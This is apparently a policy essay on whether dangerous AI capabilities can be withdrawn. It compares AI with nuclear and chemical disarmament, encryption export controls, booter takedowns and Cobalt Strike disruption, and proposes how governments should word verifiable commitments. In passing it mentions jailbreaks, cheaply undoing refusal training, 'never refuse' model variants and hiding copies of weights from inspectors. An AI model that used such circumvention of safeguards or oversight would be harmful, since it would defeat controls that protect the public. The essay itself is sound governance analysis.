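MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disputed the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because the physics is in textbooks. They argued that weapons design also depends on tacit knowledge, which designers have not put into words and perhaps could not. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is knowledge that people can express in words or symbols and therefore store and copy (their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). New designers acquire tacit knowledge mostly by working with experienced ones.

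MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if every state stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers retired without training successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent part of the design instead of copying it.

They found support in the designers' recollections. In The Independent, they write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against working at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, because he thought the design work would be no challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them working on engineering problems that had looked simple to the physicists.

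Losing the skills to build nuclear weapons might delay a rich state by some years, but probably not by decades. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945, although nobody had built one before. A state starting again would know that a bomb was possible and would have far better computers.

Building a nuclear weapon takes more than skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse. He says a state also has to dismantle the materials and institutions that supported the weapons.

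South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs and was working on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. By mid-1991 it had dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993, and international inspectors checked his government's account.

South Africa's nuclear disarmament is the most complete success of the five cases, but it gives little evidence about whether a technology can be uninvented. The country kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, under international inspection, and for some years it still had the engineers. It has no nuclear weapons today mainly because successive governments have not wanted them.

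### Chemical weapons, declared and hidden

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons. On 7 July 2023, the United States destroyed the last munition in its declared stockpile. Over 26 years, members had destroyed all 72,304.34 tonnes they had declared, under the supervision of the organisation that oversees the treaty (OPCW, 2023).

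The weakness was that members did not always declare everything. Syria joined in 2013 to avoid airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus, and declared 26 sites. The OPCW has reason to believe there are about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). If all those suspicions are right, Syria declared about a fifth of its sites.

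After 2014, the OPCW could neither confirm that Syria's declaration was complete nor find the missing weapons. It found some only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. UN News' *Syria* reports that some were of the same type as those used in the 2013 attack. The new government had arranged 32 visits for inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

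Syria is now destroying chemical weapons left by its ousted regime. In September, Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported the first such destruction since 2014. On 24 November, the head of the OPCW commended Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency report *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

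People who know how to make chemical weapons are harder to account for than the weapons themselves. Syria has arrested 18 people over the old programme, including former experts, according to AWP's *Zahlreiche Chemiewaffenbestände in Syrien entdeckt*. The Islamic State group, which never signed the treaty, also used chemical weapons during the Syrian war. When the OPCW announced the end of the declared stockpiles, its director-general said that preventing chemical weapons from re-emerging would remain a priority.

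The Chemical Weapons Convention achieved a great deal, since no one can now use or steal the 72,000 tonnes of weapons destroyed under it. But Syria hid bombs and rockets from inspectors for more than a decade, and a hard drive holding a model's weights would be much easier to hide.

### Why the United States relaxed its encryption controls

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials argued that it would help criminals hide their communications from law enforcement.

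An American company could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup> possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and computers of the time could try them all within days. Netscape therefore offered a 128-bit version of its web browser in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> (about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>) times as many possible values, far too many for those computers to try.

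The controls thus weakened the software most people abroad used for much of the decade, but they did not keep strong encryption from anyone who looked for it. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. The government opened a criminal investigation of him but dropped it in 1996 without bringing charges, and by then copies were all over the world.

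Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute the end of the export restrictions on encryption to court rulings and executive action. In 1999, a federal appeals court held that the licensing rules violated the freedom to publish source code, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. There was also commercial pressure to lift the restrictions, because online shops and banks needed strong encryption and foreign companies could sell it if American ones could not. In January 2000, the government let companies export most mass-market encryption.

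The controls, which were meant to preserve access for American investigators, were also still making ordinary users easier to attack 15 years after they ended. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, and so read traffic that users thought was secure.

### How long police takedowns reduced attacks

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Attack-for-hire websites, often called booters, sell such attacks to people with few technical skills for about $10 to $20 a month. Police have repeatedly closed these sites, and researchers have measured what happened afterwards.

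In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues used decoy computers that look useful to attackers and record each attack's target. They built a statistical model of the weekly number of attacks, allowing for the upward trend and seasonal changes such as school holidays, and estimated how far attacks fell below the expected level around particular events.

| Event | Change in attacks (per cent) | Duration (weeks) | Equivalent in weeks of expected attacks |
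|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its attack-for-hire section, October 2016 | −30 | 13 | 3.9 |
| A court sentences a man over the vDOS website, December 2017 | −24 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Police close the Webstresser website, April 2018 | −21 | 3 | 0.6 |
| A court sentences a creator of the Mirai attack network, with other actions, October 2018 | −40 | 8 | 3.2 |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32 | 10 | 3.2 |

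The last column is the reduction multiplied by its duration. The FBI operation, for example, prevented about as many attacks as a complete stop lasting 3.2 weeks would have. The most effective event by this measure was a forum's ban on advertising these services, which followed a phone call with an FBI agent.

These figures may slightly overstate the effect of enforcement. Collier and colleagues added a term to the model wherever attacks dropped well below the expected number, then compared the dates with known events, so a police action that had no effect would not appear in the table. Differences between countries do support a causal link between police action and the number of attacks, though police action did not always reduce them. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the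 operation.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 services, about half of those then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 48 came back, half of these within 19 hours. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, for at most about six weeks. By the end of that period, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, some measures of attack volume were higher than before the operation. A second wave in May 2023 closed 11 services. All of them returned, and the seizures had almost no measurable effect on attacks.

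The takedowns hurt the businesses. Sites that came back under new addresses had 80 to 90 per cent less traffic, and some operators left the market. But about a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites had tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew where else to go.

A cheaper measure worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that the attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on American targets kept rising. According to Vu and colleagues, the effect vanished soon after the advertisements stopped.

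### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network. Criminals use cracked copies of older versions for real intrusions. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware groups that used such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

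On 31 March 2023, a US court allowed Microsoft, a healthcare security group and Fortra, the company that sells the program, to disrupt the infrastructure of criminals using cracked copies. They could not delete the program from criminals' drives, so they asked internet providers to take offline the servers from which criminals use it to control hijacked computers. Microsoft promised only to slow the use of cracked copies. It expected criminals to try to recover, and said the action was "not one and done".

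The campaign has continued since then. In one week in June 2024, police in several countries and their private partners reported 690 server addresses to internet providers, which took down 593 of them, according to the National Crime Agency. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. On average, it took less than a week to take down a detected copy in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

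Fortra has a commercial interest in that 80 per cent figure, and outside counts show a smaller decline. The outside counts are not directly comparable with Fortra's figure, because they cover later years and do not separate cracked copies from licensed ones. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts the servers behind all hacking tools of this kind. Cobalt Strike's share of these servers fell from about two thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, partly because Recorded Future had started tracking more tools. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes a fall from more than 6,000 Cobalt Strike servers in 2024 to 3,944 in 2025, or at least 34 per cent, but elsewhere it gives a 2025 total of over 6,000, which would mean no clear fall.

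Some criminals may have switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver, a free alternative. Bridewell found that Sliver's share of these servers rose from about 15 per cent in 2024 to 23 per cent in 2025. But the total fell from over 15,000 servers to 10,272, so the number running Sliver rose only slightly, from roughly 2,250 to 2,381. On these figures, Sliver servers did not replace most of the missing Cobalt Strike servers.

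### What made some withdrawals last

| Case | Physical bottleneck | Need for tacit skill | Cost of copying | Did enforcement continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | High | Very high | Yes, through inspections |
| Chemical weapons | Partial, since many ingredients have civilian uses | Moderate | High | Yes, though Syria evaded it |
| Encryption software | None | Low for users | Almost nothing | No, the government relaxed the rules |
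| Attack-for-hire websites | None | Low for customers | Low | In waves, months or years apart |
| Cracked Cobalt Strike | None | Moderate | Almost nothing | Yes, almost continuously |

The longest-lasting reductions came where the technology was physical and expensive to reproduce. These five cases cannot show which feature mattered most, because the features tend to occur together. Nuclear weapons, for example, require rare material and scarce skills and are very expensive. South Africa and most of the countries that destroyed chemical weapons also cooperated, while criminals and PGP users did not.

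The two criminal cases better show the effect of enforcement, because copying was easy in both. Police closed attack-for-hire sites on particular days, and attacks recovered within weeks. Fortra and its partners kept sending notices until each server went offline, and the decline they reported lasted at least two years. Even if Fortra overstates the decline, continued pressure seems to achieve more than an occasional large operation.

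An unreleased AI model resembles the weapons more than the other cases, because few people hold it and it is expensive to create. But it is much cheaper to copy than a bomb, so a developer could deceive a government that relied on the developer's declaration, as Syria deceived the OPCW.

A hosted model is more like an attack-for-hire website, because its customers depend on a service that somebody can close. The main difference is that Anthropic obeyed the order to withdraw Fable 5 within hours, while many operators of attack-for-hire sites moved to new addresses. In both cases, customers could turn to another supplier.

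A downloadable model such as Kimi K3 most resembles PGP, which anyone could copy and keep. The Cobalt Strike campaign suggests that pursuing the servers criminals use in attacks could limit misuse even when the copies can't be recovered. But this would work less well against the models themselves. A Cobalt Strike server has to communicate with the computers it controls, so researchers can find it by scanning the internet, whereas someone can run a downloaded model on a private machine that accepts no outside connections. Defenders could still take down the attacker's other servers, whether or not a model had helped to set them up.

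### Does dangerous AI also depend on tacit skill?

If dangerous AI depended on skills that people can't write down, a long halt might partly uninvent it. Training the most capable models plausibly does depend on such skills. Engineers have to choose data, notice when a run is going wrong and decide which experiments to pursue, and they learn much of this on the job.

But that skill has already spread widely. Z.ai matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits within about four months, and DeepSeek has published its method for training a reasoning model. The rest of the knowledge would disappear only if a halt lasted long enough for thousands of engineers to leave the field without teaching anyone. Even then, a later developer could study the published models and papers.

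The argument is much weaker for using a model that already exists. MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about tacit knowledge depends on nobody being able to store it in a file. But a model can acquire a skill during training that nobody has written down as instructions, and its weights are a file that anyone can then copy. A weapons designer's experience may be lost when the designer retires, but a stored copy of GLM-5.3 will be just as good at building exploits in 20 years, though the software it can attack may have changed.

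Models can also supply skills that their users lack. The reporter who found a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on had never written code. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 could gather hard-to-find public information and present it in a way non-experts can understand. It also cites tests in which language models helped non-experts quickly identify dangerous pathogens.

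The evidence on pathogens has limited relevance to tacit skill, because these tests did not measure whether a model could replace the practical skill needed to grow and spread a pathogen. A pathogen's name is explicit knowledge, which people could always copy. A model can explain a laboratory procedure and suggest what went wrong, but somebody still has to carry out the procedure.

Hacking is different because the whole task can take place on a computer, so an AI agent can do the work itself. Tacit skill is therefore a stronger barrier in biology than in hacking, though it may weaken if models get better at coaching beginners or controlling laboratory equipment. A government that relies on this barrier should keep testing what beginners can do with the latest models, including downloadable ones.

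### Is nuclear nonproliferation a useful comparison?

Sam Altman of OpenAI, UN secretary-general António Guterres and others have proposed a global AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to the atomic agency as an example.

The best argument for comparing AI with nuclear weapons is that both need physical inputs that few countries control. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept this point in *AI and the A-bomb*. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model needs specialised chips. By their estimate, the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI. They also see a useful precedent in American help to the Soviet Union with permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.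 Rivals could likewise share technology that makes AI safer.

But Klyman and Piliero think the differences between nuclear technology and AI matter more. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can look for activities that have no peaceful purpose. AI can't be divided this way, since a model that helps chemists find new drugs may also help someone make a nerve agent. Moving reactors and centrifuges across a border is also fairly easy to notice, unlike sending a file.

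AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. The article compares the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. It concedes that chip controls can delay competitors.

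That concession narrows the disagreement. Restricting chips limits who can train the next generation of models, even if some chips get past the controls, but it hardly limits who can run a published model. The nuclear comparison is therefore much more useful to a government that wants to slow future development than to one that wants to withdraw a capability people already have.

AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons are unusual because even an old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This is true of military power in general, but an old model may be all an attacker needs for a particular task, such as breaking into a hospital that runs unpatched software.

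Nuclear controls were also hard to maintain, even with a good bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the controls required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. In June 2025, for example, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities. Keeping an existing AI capability equally scarce would probably take more effort and achieve less.

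Pan and Cheng think that nuclear-style inspection is no longer enough once people can run capable models on their own hardware. They suggest an approach borrowed from climate policy, in which governments would tax a model according to how much it could contribute to chemical, biological or nuclear risks, and spend the money on detecting and preventing weapons programmes. Such a tax might discourage developers from publishing more dangerous models and could help pay for defences against those already released, but it would not recover any copies of them.

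## How should a government word a commitment it can keep?

Suppose a minister promises that a bill "will keep AI hacking tools out of criminals' hands". No law can do that for a model such as GLM-5.3, because criminals may already have copies and nobody can find them all. The bill could still keep the best hosted models from thousands of unskilled criminals for a year or two, which may be well worth the trouble. But the minister has promised complete and permanent success, so the first criminal caught with a downloaded model would make the law look like a failure. Until then, officials would have no way to tell whether it was doing any good.

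### What a commitment has to name

People can check a commitment only if they know what would count as breaking it. For a restriction on an AI capability, a government has to answer seven questions:

- Which models, or what level of capability, does the restriction cover?
- Whose access will it reduce?
- By what means?
- For how long?
- How will anyone measure success, and against what starting point?
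- What risk will remain if everything works as intended?
- Which events would make the government revise the commitment?

A commitment should usually name a capability and a test for it, because a list of named models goes out of date within months. Success should be judged by both what the government does and what it achieves. Anyone can check whether a website deleted a file within two days of an order, but the deletion may have made no difference to attackers. The risk that a safeguard fails is also separate from the risk that remains when it works, since an identity check can work perfectly and still admit a criminal who has no record.

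### Does the restriction buy time?

Supporters of a restriction often say it gives defenders time. Commey proposes that reviewers examine any such claim before a government or company relies on it. The reviewers would name the groups the restriction affects and list the other ways each group could get the capability. They would estimate how much each group would gain from a release by a stated date, and how well it could turn that gain into attacks or protection. Finally, they would state what protection defenders can put in place and when. Commey would put the same questions to anyone who claims that releasing a model "democratizes" a capability.

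The answers would go into a memorandum that gives each group's chance of access with and without the restriction. For the invented criminal group in the section on delay, it would state that closing the resellers lowers the chance of access within three years from 95 to 78 per cent. This estimate is less inspiring than the minister's sentence, but it could be checked against later evidence.

At present, nobody could fill in such a memorandum with much confidence. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long skilled attackers need to find a substitute and how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defenders. Some of the evidence should be fairly easy to collect. Cloud providers can count how often banned users return, and software maintainers can record how long they take to turn a report into a tested patch. Until such records exist, officials should give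 a wide range and explain where it comes from.

Commey would also tie a defender-first window to milestones, such as tested patches, protected systems and help for organisations that could not install the fixes alone. By that standard, the number of flaws maintainers fixed matters more than the number Project Glasswing found. As of November, maintainers were known to have patched only 12 per cent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported.

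The developer should not be the only one to answer these questions. A company that sells controlled access earns money from a restriction whether or not the restriction protects anyone. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard has an incentive to avoid restrictions, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

### How other fields grade their promises

Public health, arms control and safety law have all had to describe success that falls short of certainty. Their terms are more precise than "stop" or "prevent", and most of these terms are of some use in wording commitments about AI.

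| Term | What it promises | A comparable promise about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A reduction to a locally acceptable level, with continuing effort | Fewer casual users get versions of a model that never refuse |
| Elimination | Zero cases in a defined area, with continuing effort | No government computer runs a banned model, and audits continue |
| Eradication | Zero cases worldwide, permanently, with no further effort | Nobody anywhere can use the capability again |
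| Effective verification | Detection of any violation large enough to matter, in time to respond | Inspectors find a secret training programme before it produces a model |
| Timely detection of a significant quantity | Early detection if enough material for a bomb goes missing | Inspectors notice if a stated number of chips disappears |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Every precaution, unless the cost is grossly out of proportion | A host adopts every safeguard that passes this test |

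**Public health.** The definitions in the first three rows come from a 1997 workshop, summarised in Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. The workshop also distinguished between eliminating a disease and eliminating the infection that causes it. For example, vaccination and clean deliveries can stop newborn babies from getting tetanus, even though the bacterium will remain in the soil. A government could likewise aim for no successful AI-assisted attacks on its water companies without claiming to have removed any model from the world.

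Dowdle gives three main signs that people could eradicate a disease: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a practical test for infection, and no place for the germ to survive outside humans. Published weights do badly on all three, because governments cannot stop people from copying them privately, no test reveals a copy on an unplugged drive, and the model can survive on any such drive.

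Smallpox met the conditions, and vaccination campaigns eradicated it. The workshop did not call it extinct, because extinction, a fifth category, requires the germ to be gone from laboratories too. If a developer withdraws a hosted model from all its customers but keeps the weights, the result is closer to eradication than to extinction, and even that is true only if nobody else has a comparable model.

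Some health terms would mislead the public if politicians borrowed them without defining them. For example, the World Health Organization has aimed to eliminate leprosy "as a public health problem", by which it meant fewer than one case per 10,000 people. A promise to eliminate AI hacking "as a security problem" would sound like a promise of zero attacks unless the government published a similar threshold.

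**Arms control.** The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a speech by Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, about the new INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range missiles. Nitze called verification effective if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. He admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile. Only a right to inspect anywhere at any time offered hope of ruling this out, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on its own territory. But he argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing.

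This reasoning does not work for a hidden copy of an AI model. The copy needs no test flights or bases, and a small team can run it on two servers in an ordinary building. Nitze's standard is more useful for activities that need a lot of hardware, such as training a leading model or running thousands of copies at once.

The treaty's later history also shows why a commitment should say how long both its ban and its inspections will last. The INF ban had no end date, but on-site inspections stopped in May 2001 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). The United States later accused Russia of developing a forbidden missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials said that Russia had equipped several battalions with the missile, while Russia denied any violation. The United States left the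 treaty in 2019.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets "significant quantities" of nuclear material, which Bunn's *International Safeguards* gives as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the diversion of that much material early enough for others to act. The IAEA's glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible and that the agency instead seeks to provide "credible assurances", which it reports every year. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that inspectors might not discover every undeclared site.

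For AI, the quantity would have to be chips, since a single copy of the weights is as useful as a thousand. How often to inspect then depends on how many chips are missing. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 100 H100s would need nearly four months to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the limit in their draft treaty, so a monthly count would reveal the loss before the chips reached that limit. But 1,000 H100s would need only about 12 days, so a government worried about a diversion of that size would need continuous monitoring.

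Nuclear inspectors can stop monitoring material once it is used up or too diluted to recover. Running a model does not use up its weights, so a promise to monitor them has no natural end.

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, this has meant taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The rule suits hosted models because a provider can keep adding safeguards as they become cheaper or the danger grows. It could also apply to a developer deciding whether to publish weights, but once the weights are public, the developer has few precautions left to take. The rule's main weakness is that somebody has to estimate the risk. Mining companies had decades of accident records to work from, while AI companies have only a few years of records for models that change every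 few months.

### The minister's sentence, rewritten

The minister's bill would need at least three commitments, because the government has different powers over hosted models, downloadable models and models that nobody has trained yet. The table shows one way to write them, using invented targets and dates.

| | Hosted models | Downloadable models | Models not yet trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Models that can break into a well-protected network unaided, on a named test | Existing models that can build working exploits, such as GLM-5.3 | Models trained in the country with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
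| Whose access it reduces | People who cannot prove their identity or who have misused a model | Casual users of domestic download sites | Everyone outside the developer, until testing ends |
| Means | Identity checks, filters, monitoring and bans | Removal of versions that never refuse; money for patching in hospitals and water companies | Declared training runs; hacking tests before release; no publication of weights above a set score |
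| Duration | Two years | Two years for removals, five for patching | Three years, renewable |
| Measure of success | Outside testers find no universal jailbreak in 500 hours; hosts close accounts within a day of detecting an attack | Downloads of altered versions fall by half from their 2026 level; funded organisations install urgent patches within 14 days | Auditors find no undeclared run, and every released model has a published test result |
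| Remaining risk | Narrow jailbreaks, false identities and resold accounts | Anyone with a copy, or access to a foreign site, keeps the capability | Foreign models, smaller models with the same skills, and stolen weights |
| Reason to revise | Someone finds a universal jailbreak, or a downloadable model passes the test | Downloads move to foreign sites, or a much better model appears | A model below the FLOP threshold passes the hacking test |

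The first row matters most for hosted models. If the minister restricted every hosted model that can build browser exploits, the rule would hardly delay a criminal who can run GLM-5.3. The commitment therefore covers a capability that downloadable models have not yet shown. If one shows it, the government should reconsider the restriction at once instead of waiting two years.

For downloadable models, the patching target is more useful than the removals. A fall in downloads from American sites could just mean that people had found the files elsewhere, but a repaired system is safer whichever model the attacker uses. The limit on publishing new weights would also need the legal protections discussed earlier, since American courts might treat publication as speech.

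The bill should also protect defenders from the restriction. After commercial safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigation of its own break-in, Commey suggested an emergency mode for identified responders, with access limited to one incident and a log that nobody can secretly alter. He also suggested that critical organisations keep an approved model on their own servers. The minister could make an easily checked promise that a hospital under attack would get either emergency access or an approved model within an hour.

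None of the measures in the table counts cyberattacks. The government should publish attack figures, but attacks rise and fall for many reasons, and the public records for 2026 could not show what effect AI had. A minister who promised fewer attacks might take credit or blame for a change that was due to luck.

In a speech, the three commitments could still be short: "For the next two years, this law will make the best commercial AI harder for criminals to misuse. Criminals can already download other hacking tools, and we cannot take those back, so we will pay to repair hospital and water company systems. New models will have to pass tests before anyone can release them here."

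### How do real promises compare?

Official and corporate statements about AI often use undefined words. In their abstract, Scher and colleagues promise to halt the advance of dangerous capabilities "while preserving access to current, safe AI applications". Their full draft is precise about training limits, but most people would hear only the abstract's summary. By December 2026, the "current" models included several that could write exploits. It would be more accurate to say that the agreement stops large new training runs and leaves existing models in use, including some that help hackers.

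Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was vaguer when he lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had worked with the company for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. No test could show whether Fable has such alignment. If he had instead said how well the new classifier blocks the jailbreak that Amazon reported, outsiders could at least have asked for the test results.

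China's 2023 rules on generative AI have similarly broad aims, such as healthy development of the technology and protection of national security, but their duties are much easier to check. As Commey summarises them, companies that offer AI services to the public have duties on content, data, labelling and incidents, and those that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. An official can look up whether a company has registered. The rules do not cover research or a company's internal use, and they give Beijing no power over copies abroad. Registration also shows only that a company has followed the procedure, which may not make its service safer.

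The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). However, the programme is voluntary, and a classified benchmark determines which models it covers. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* notes that the order has no specifics on safety testing. The White House settled the details in August but had still not published them in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models should have been tested or whether they passed.

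Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is the frankest of these texts about remaining risk. The company wrote that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any provider today. It aimed instead to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find, and to detect and stop successful ones quickly. It also acknowledged that keeping customers' data for 30 days makes Fable less attractive to some of them. This is close to the reasoning in British safety law. But Anthropic did not say how expensive or how quickly, so nobody could show that it had fallen short. It could have promised, for instance, to close an account within a day of detecting an attack.

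Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they also acknowledge that progress in AI could make it less effective. The most common omission in these texts is an event that would force a review.

### Which promises would a rival country believe?

A promise to another country needs more support than a promise to voters, because the other country may be an enemy and has no court to turn to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about future systems, but two governments that agreed not to use their existing hacking models against each other would face many of the same problems.

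A government can easily give a diplomatic assurance it doesn't intend to keep, so an assurance alone is weak evidence of what it will do. Making a sacrifice in advance doesn't help much, because a government that planned to break its word would gladly make the same sacrifice to keep its rivals calm. Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that fall only on a government that breaks its word. A public pledge puts its reputation at stake, but that may not be enough to deter it if breaking the pledge would bring an enormous advantage. A government could also deposit valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it broke the agreement. Few governments have tried anything like this, and the deposit might have to be very large.

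The strongest assurance is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action taken now that makes the forbidden behaviour difficult or impossible later. For AI, a rival would have to believe that none of the systems it knows about is capable of the forbidden behaviour, and that no secret systems exist. Training a model to refuse is not enough, because anyone with the weights can cheaply undo that training. Proving that no secret systems exist might require tracking most of a country's AI chips.

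A government should therefore avoid promising a rival that it has deleted a hacking model or will never use one. Promises about where its large clusters are and inspectors' right to visit them are more credible, because large clusters leave traces. Such promises would limit large-scale use and new training, but the other side would still be exposed to a single hidden copy.

Rivals also have to consider whether the next government will keep the commitment. For example, the United States stopped enforcing its export rule for model weights within months, under a new president. A law or treaty with a long notice period is harder to abandon than an executive order. Patell and Guest add that regular talks can renew an assurance as governments change.

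They are more hopeful about partial reassurance. A rival only needs enough confidence in the promise that waiting seems better than attacking or racing recklessly. The promise can also be temporary if the rival expects to catch up. Other developers tend to match hacking models within months, so even a short commitment could cover much of the period in which one side has an advantage.

### Could careful wording do harm?

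Politicians may worry that modest promises will not win votes or money, and Dowdle's account of public health gives this worry some support. He writes that eradication programmes appeal to funders because they set high standards, train staff and help to build up health services. He also lists a clear objective and a definite end among their advantages. But he warns that a failed campaign wastes money and damages credibility and health workers' confidence, and the early campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws all failed. A government can keep an ambitious goal, such as making hospitals safe from AI-assisted attacks, as long as it says separately what this particular law will do. Exact wording may also help it to win trust, since voters can hold a government to a promise only if they can tell when it has broken it.

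A second worry is that admitting the limits of enforcement will encourage cheating. Critics of arms control argued this during the Cold War. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that American officials had dismissed some Soviet violations as insignificant, and that the Soviet Union then committed serious ones. If the complaint was fair, governments should not excuse small violations, but they can still be honest about what they might miss. The INF Treaty banned every intermediate-range missile, even though Nitze admitted that inspectors might not find every one. An AI law can likewise prohibit all undeclared training runs above a threshold and promise to detect only the large ones. The foreword to the physicist Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification says that arguments about verification often hide a disagreement about whether to have arms control at all, so people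 who demand perfect proof may oppose the agreement itself.

Stating the gaps could also help attackers. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that early access to new models could give the government a strategic advantage in hacking and defence, which it would want to keep private. It also reports the critics' reply that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods.

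Both sides have a point, and a government can largely satisfy both by disclosing what kinds of gaps exist but not how to exploit them. Anthropic, for example, told the public that narrow jailbreaks exist but did not explain how to perform them. Officials could give the details to independent auditors who are bound to keep them secret. Many of the largest gaps are already public knowledge, such as the fact that GLM-5.3 is available for download.

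Any precise rule may also become outdated. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, as saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had cleared the necessary process. He was exaggerating, but a list of dangerous models could go out of date before it took effect. This is a reason to define the rule by capability and to name the events that would trigger a review. Commey suggests reviewing a decision when new foreign weights appear, the cost of running a model falls sharply, people remove its safeguards, or defenders fail to make the repairs they promised. Officials could update the tests each year without a new law.

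The hardest objection is that waiting for measurable success could be fatal, so Barnett wants governments to act before anyone knows where the points of no return are. Bengio and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, that governments that act too early may become stuck with measures that do not work.

A government that acts early can still make a commitment that people can check if it promises measurable steps, since it cannot measure a catastrophe it has prevented. Barnett himself recommends tracking AI chips, equipping new ones to report their location and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. A government could promise to locate 95 per cent of the advanced chips in its territory within a year, and publish its estimate of the rest. This would show whether it could still impose stricter controls if it later needed them, although it would not prove that the world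 was safer.

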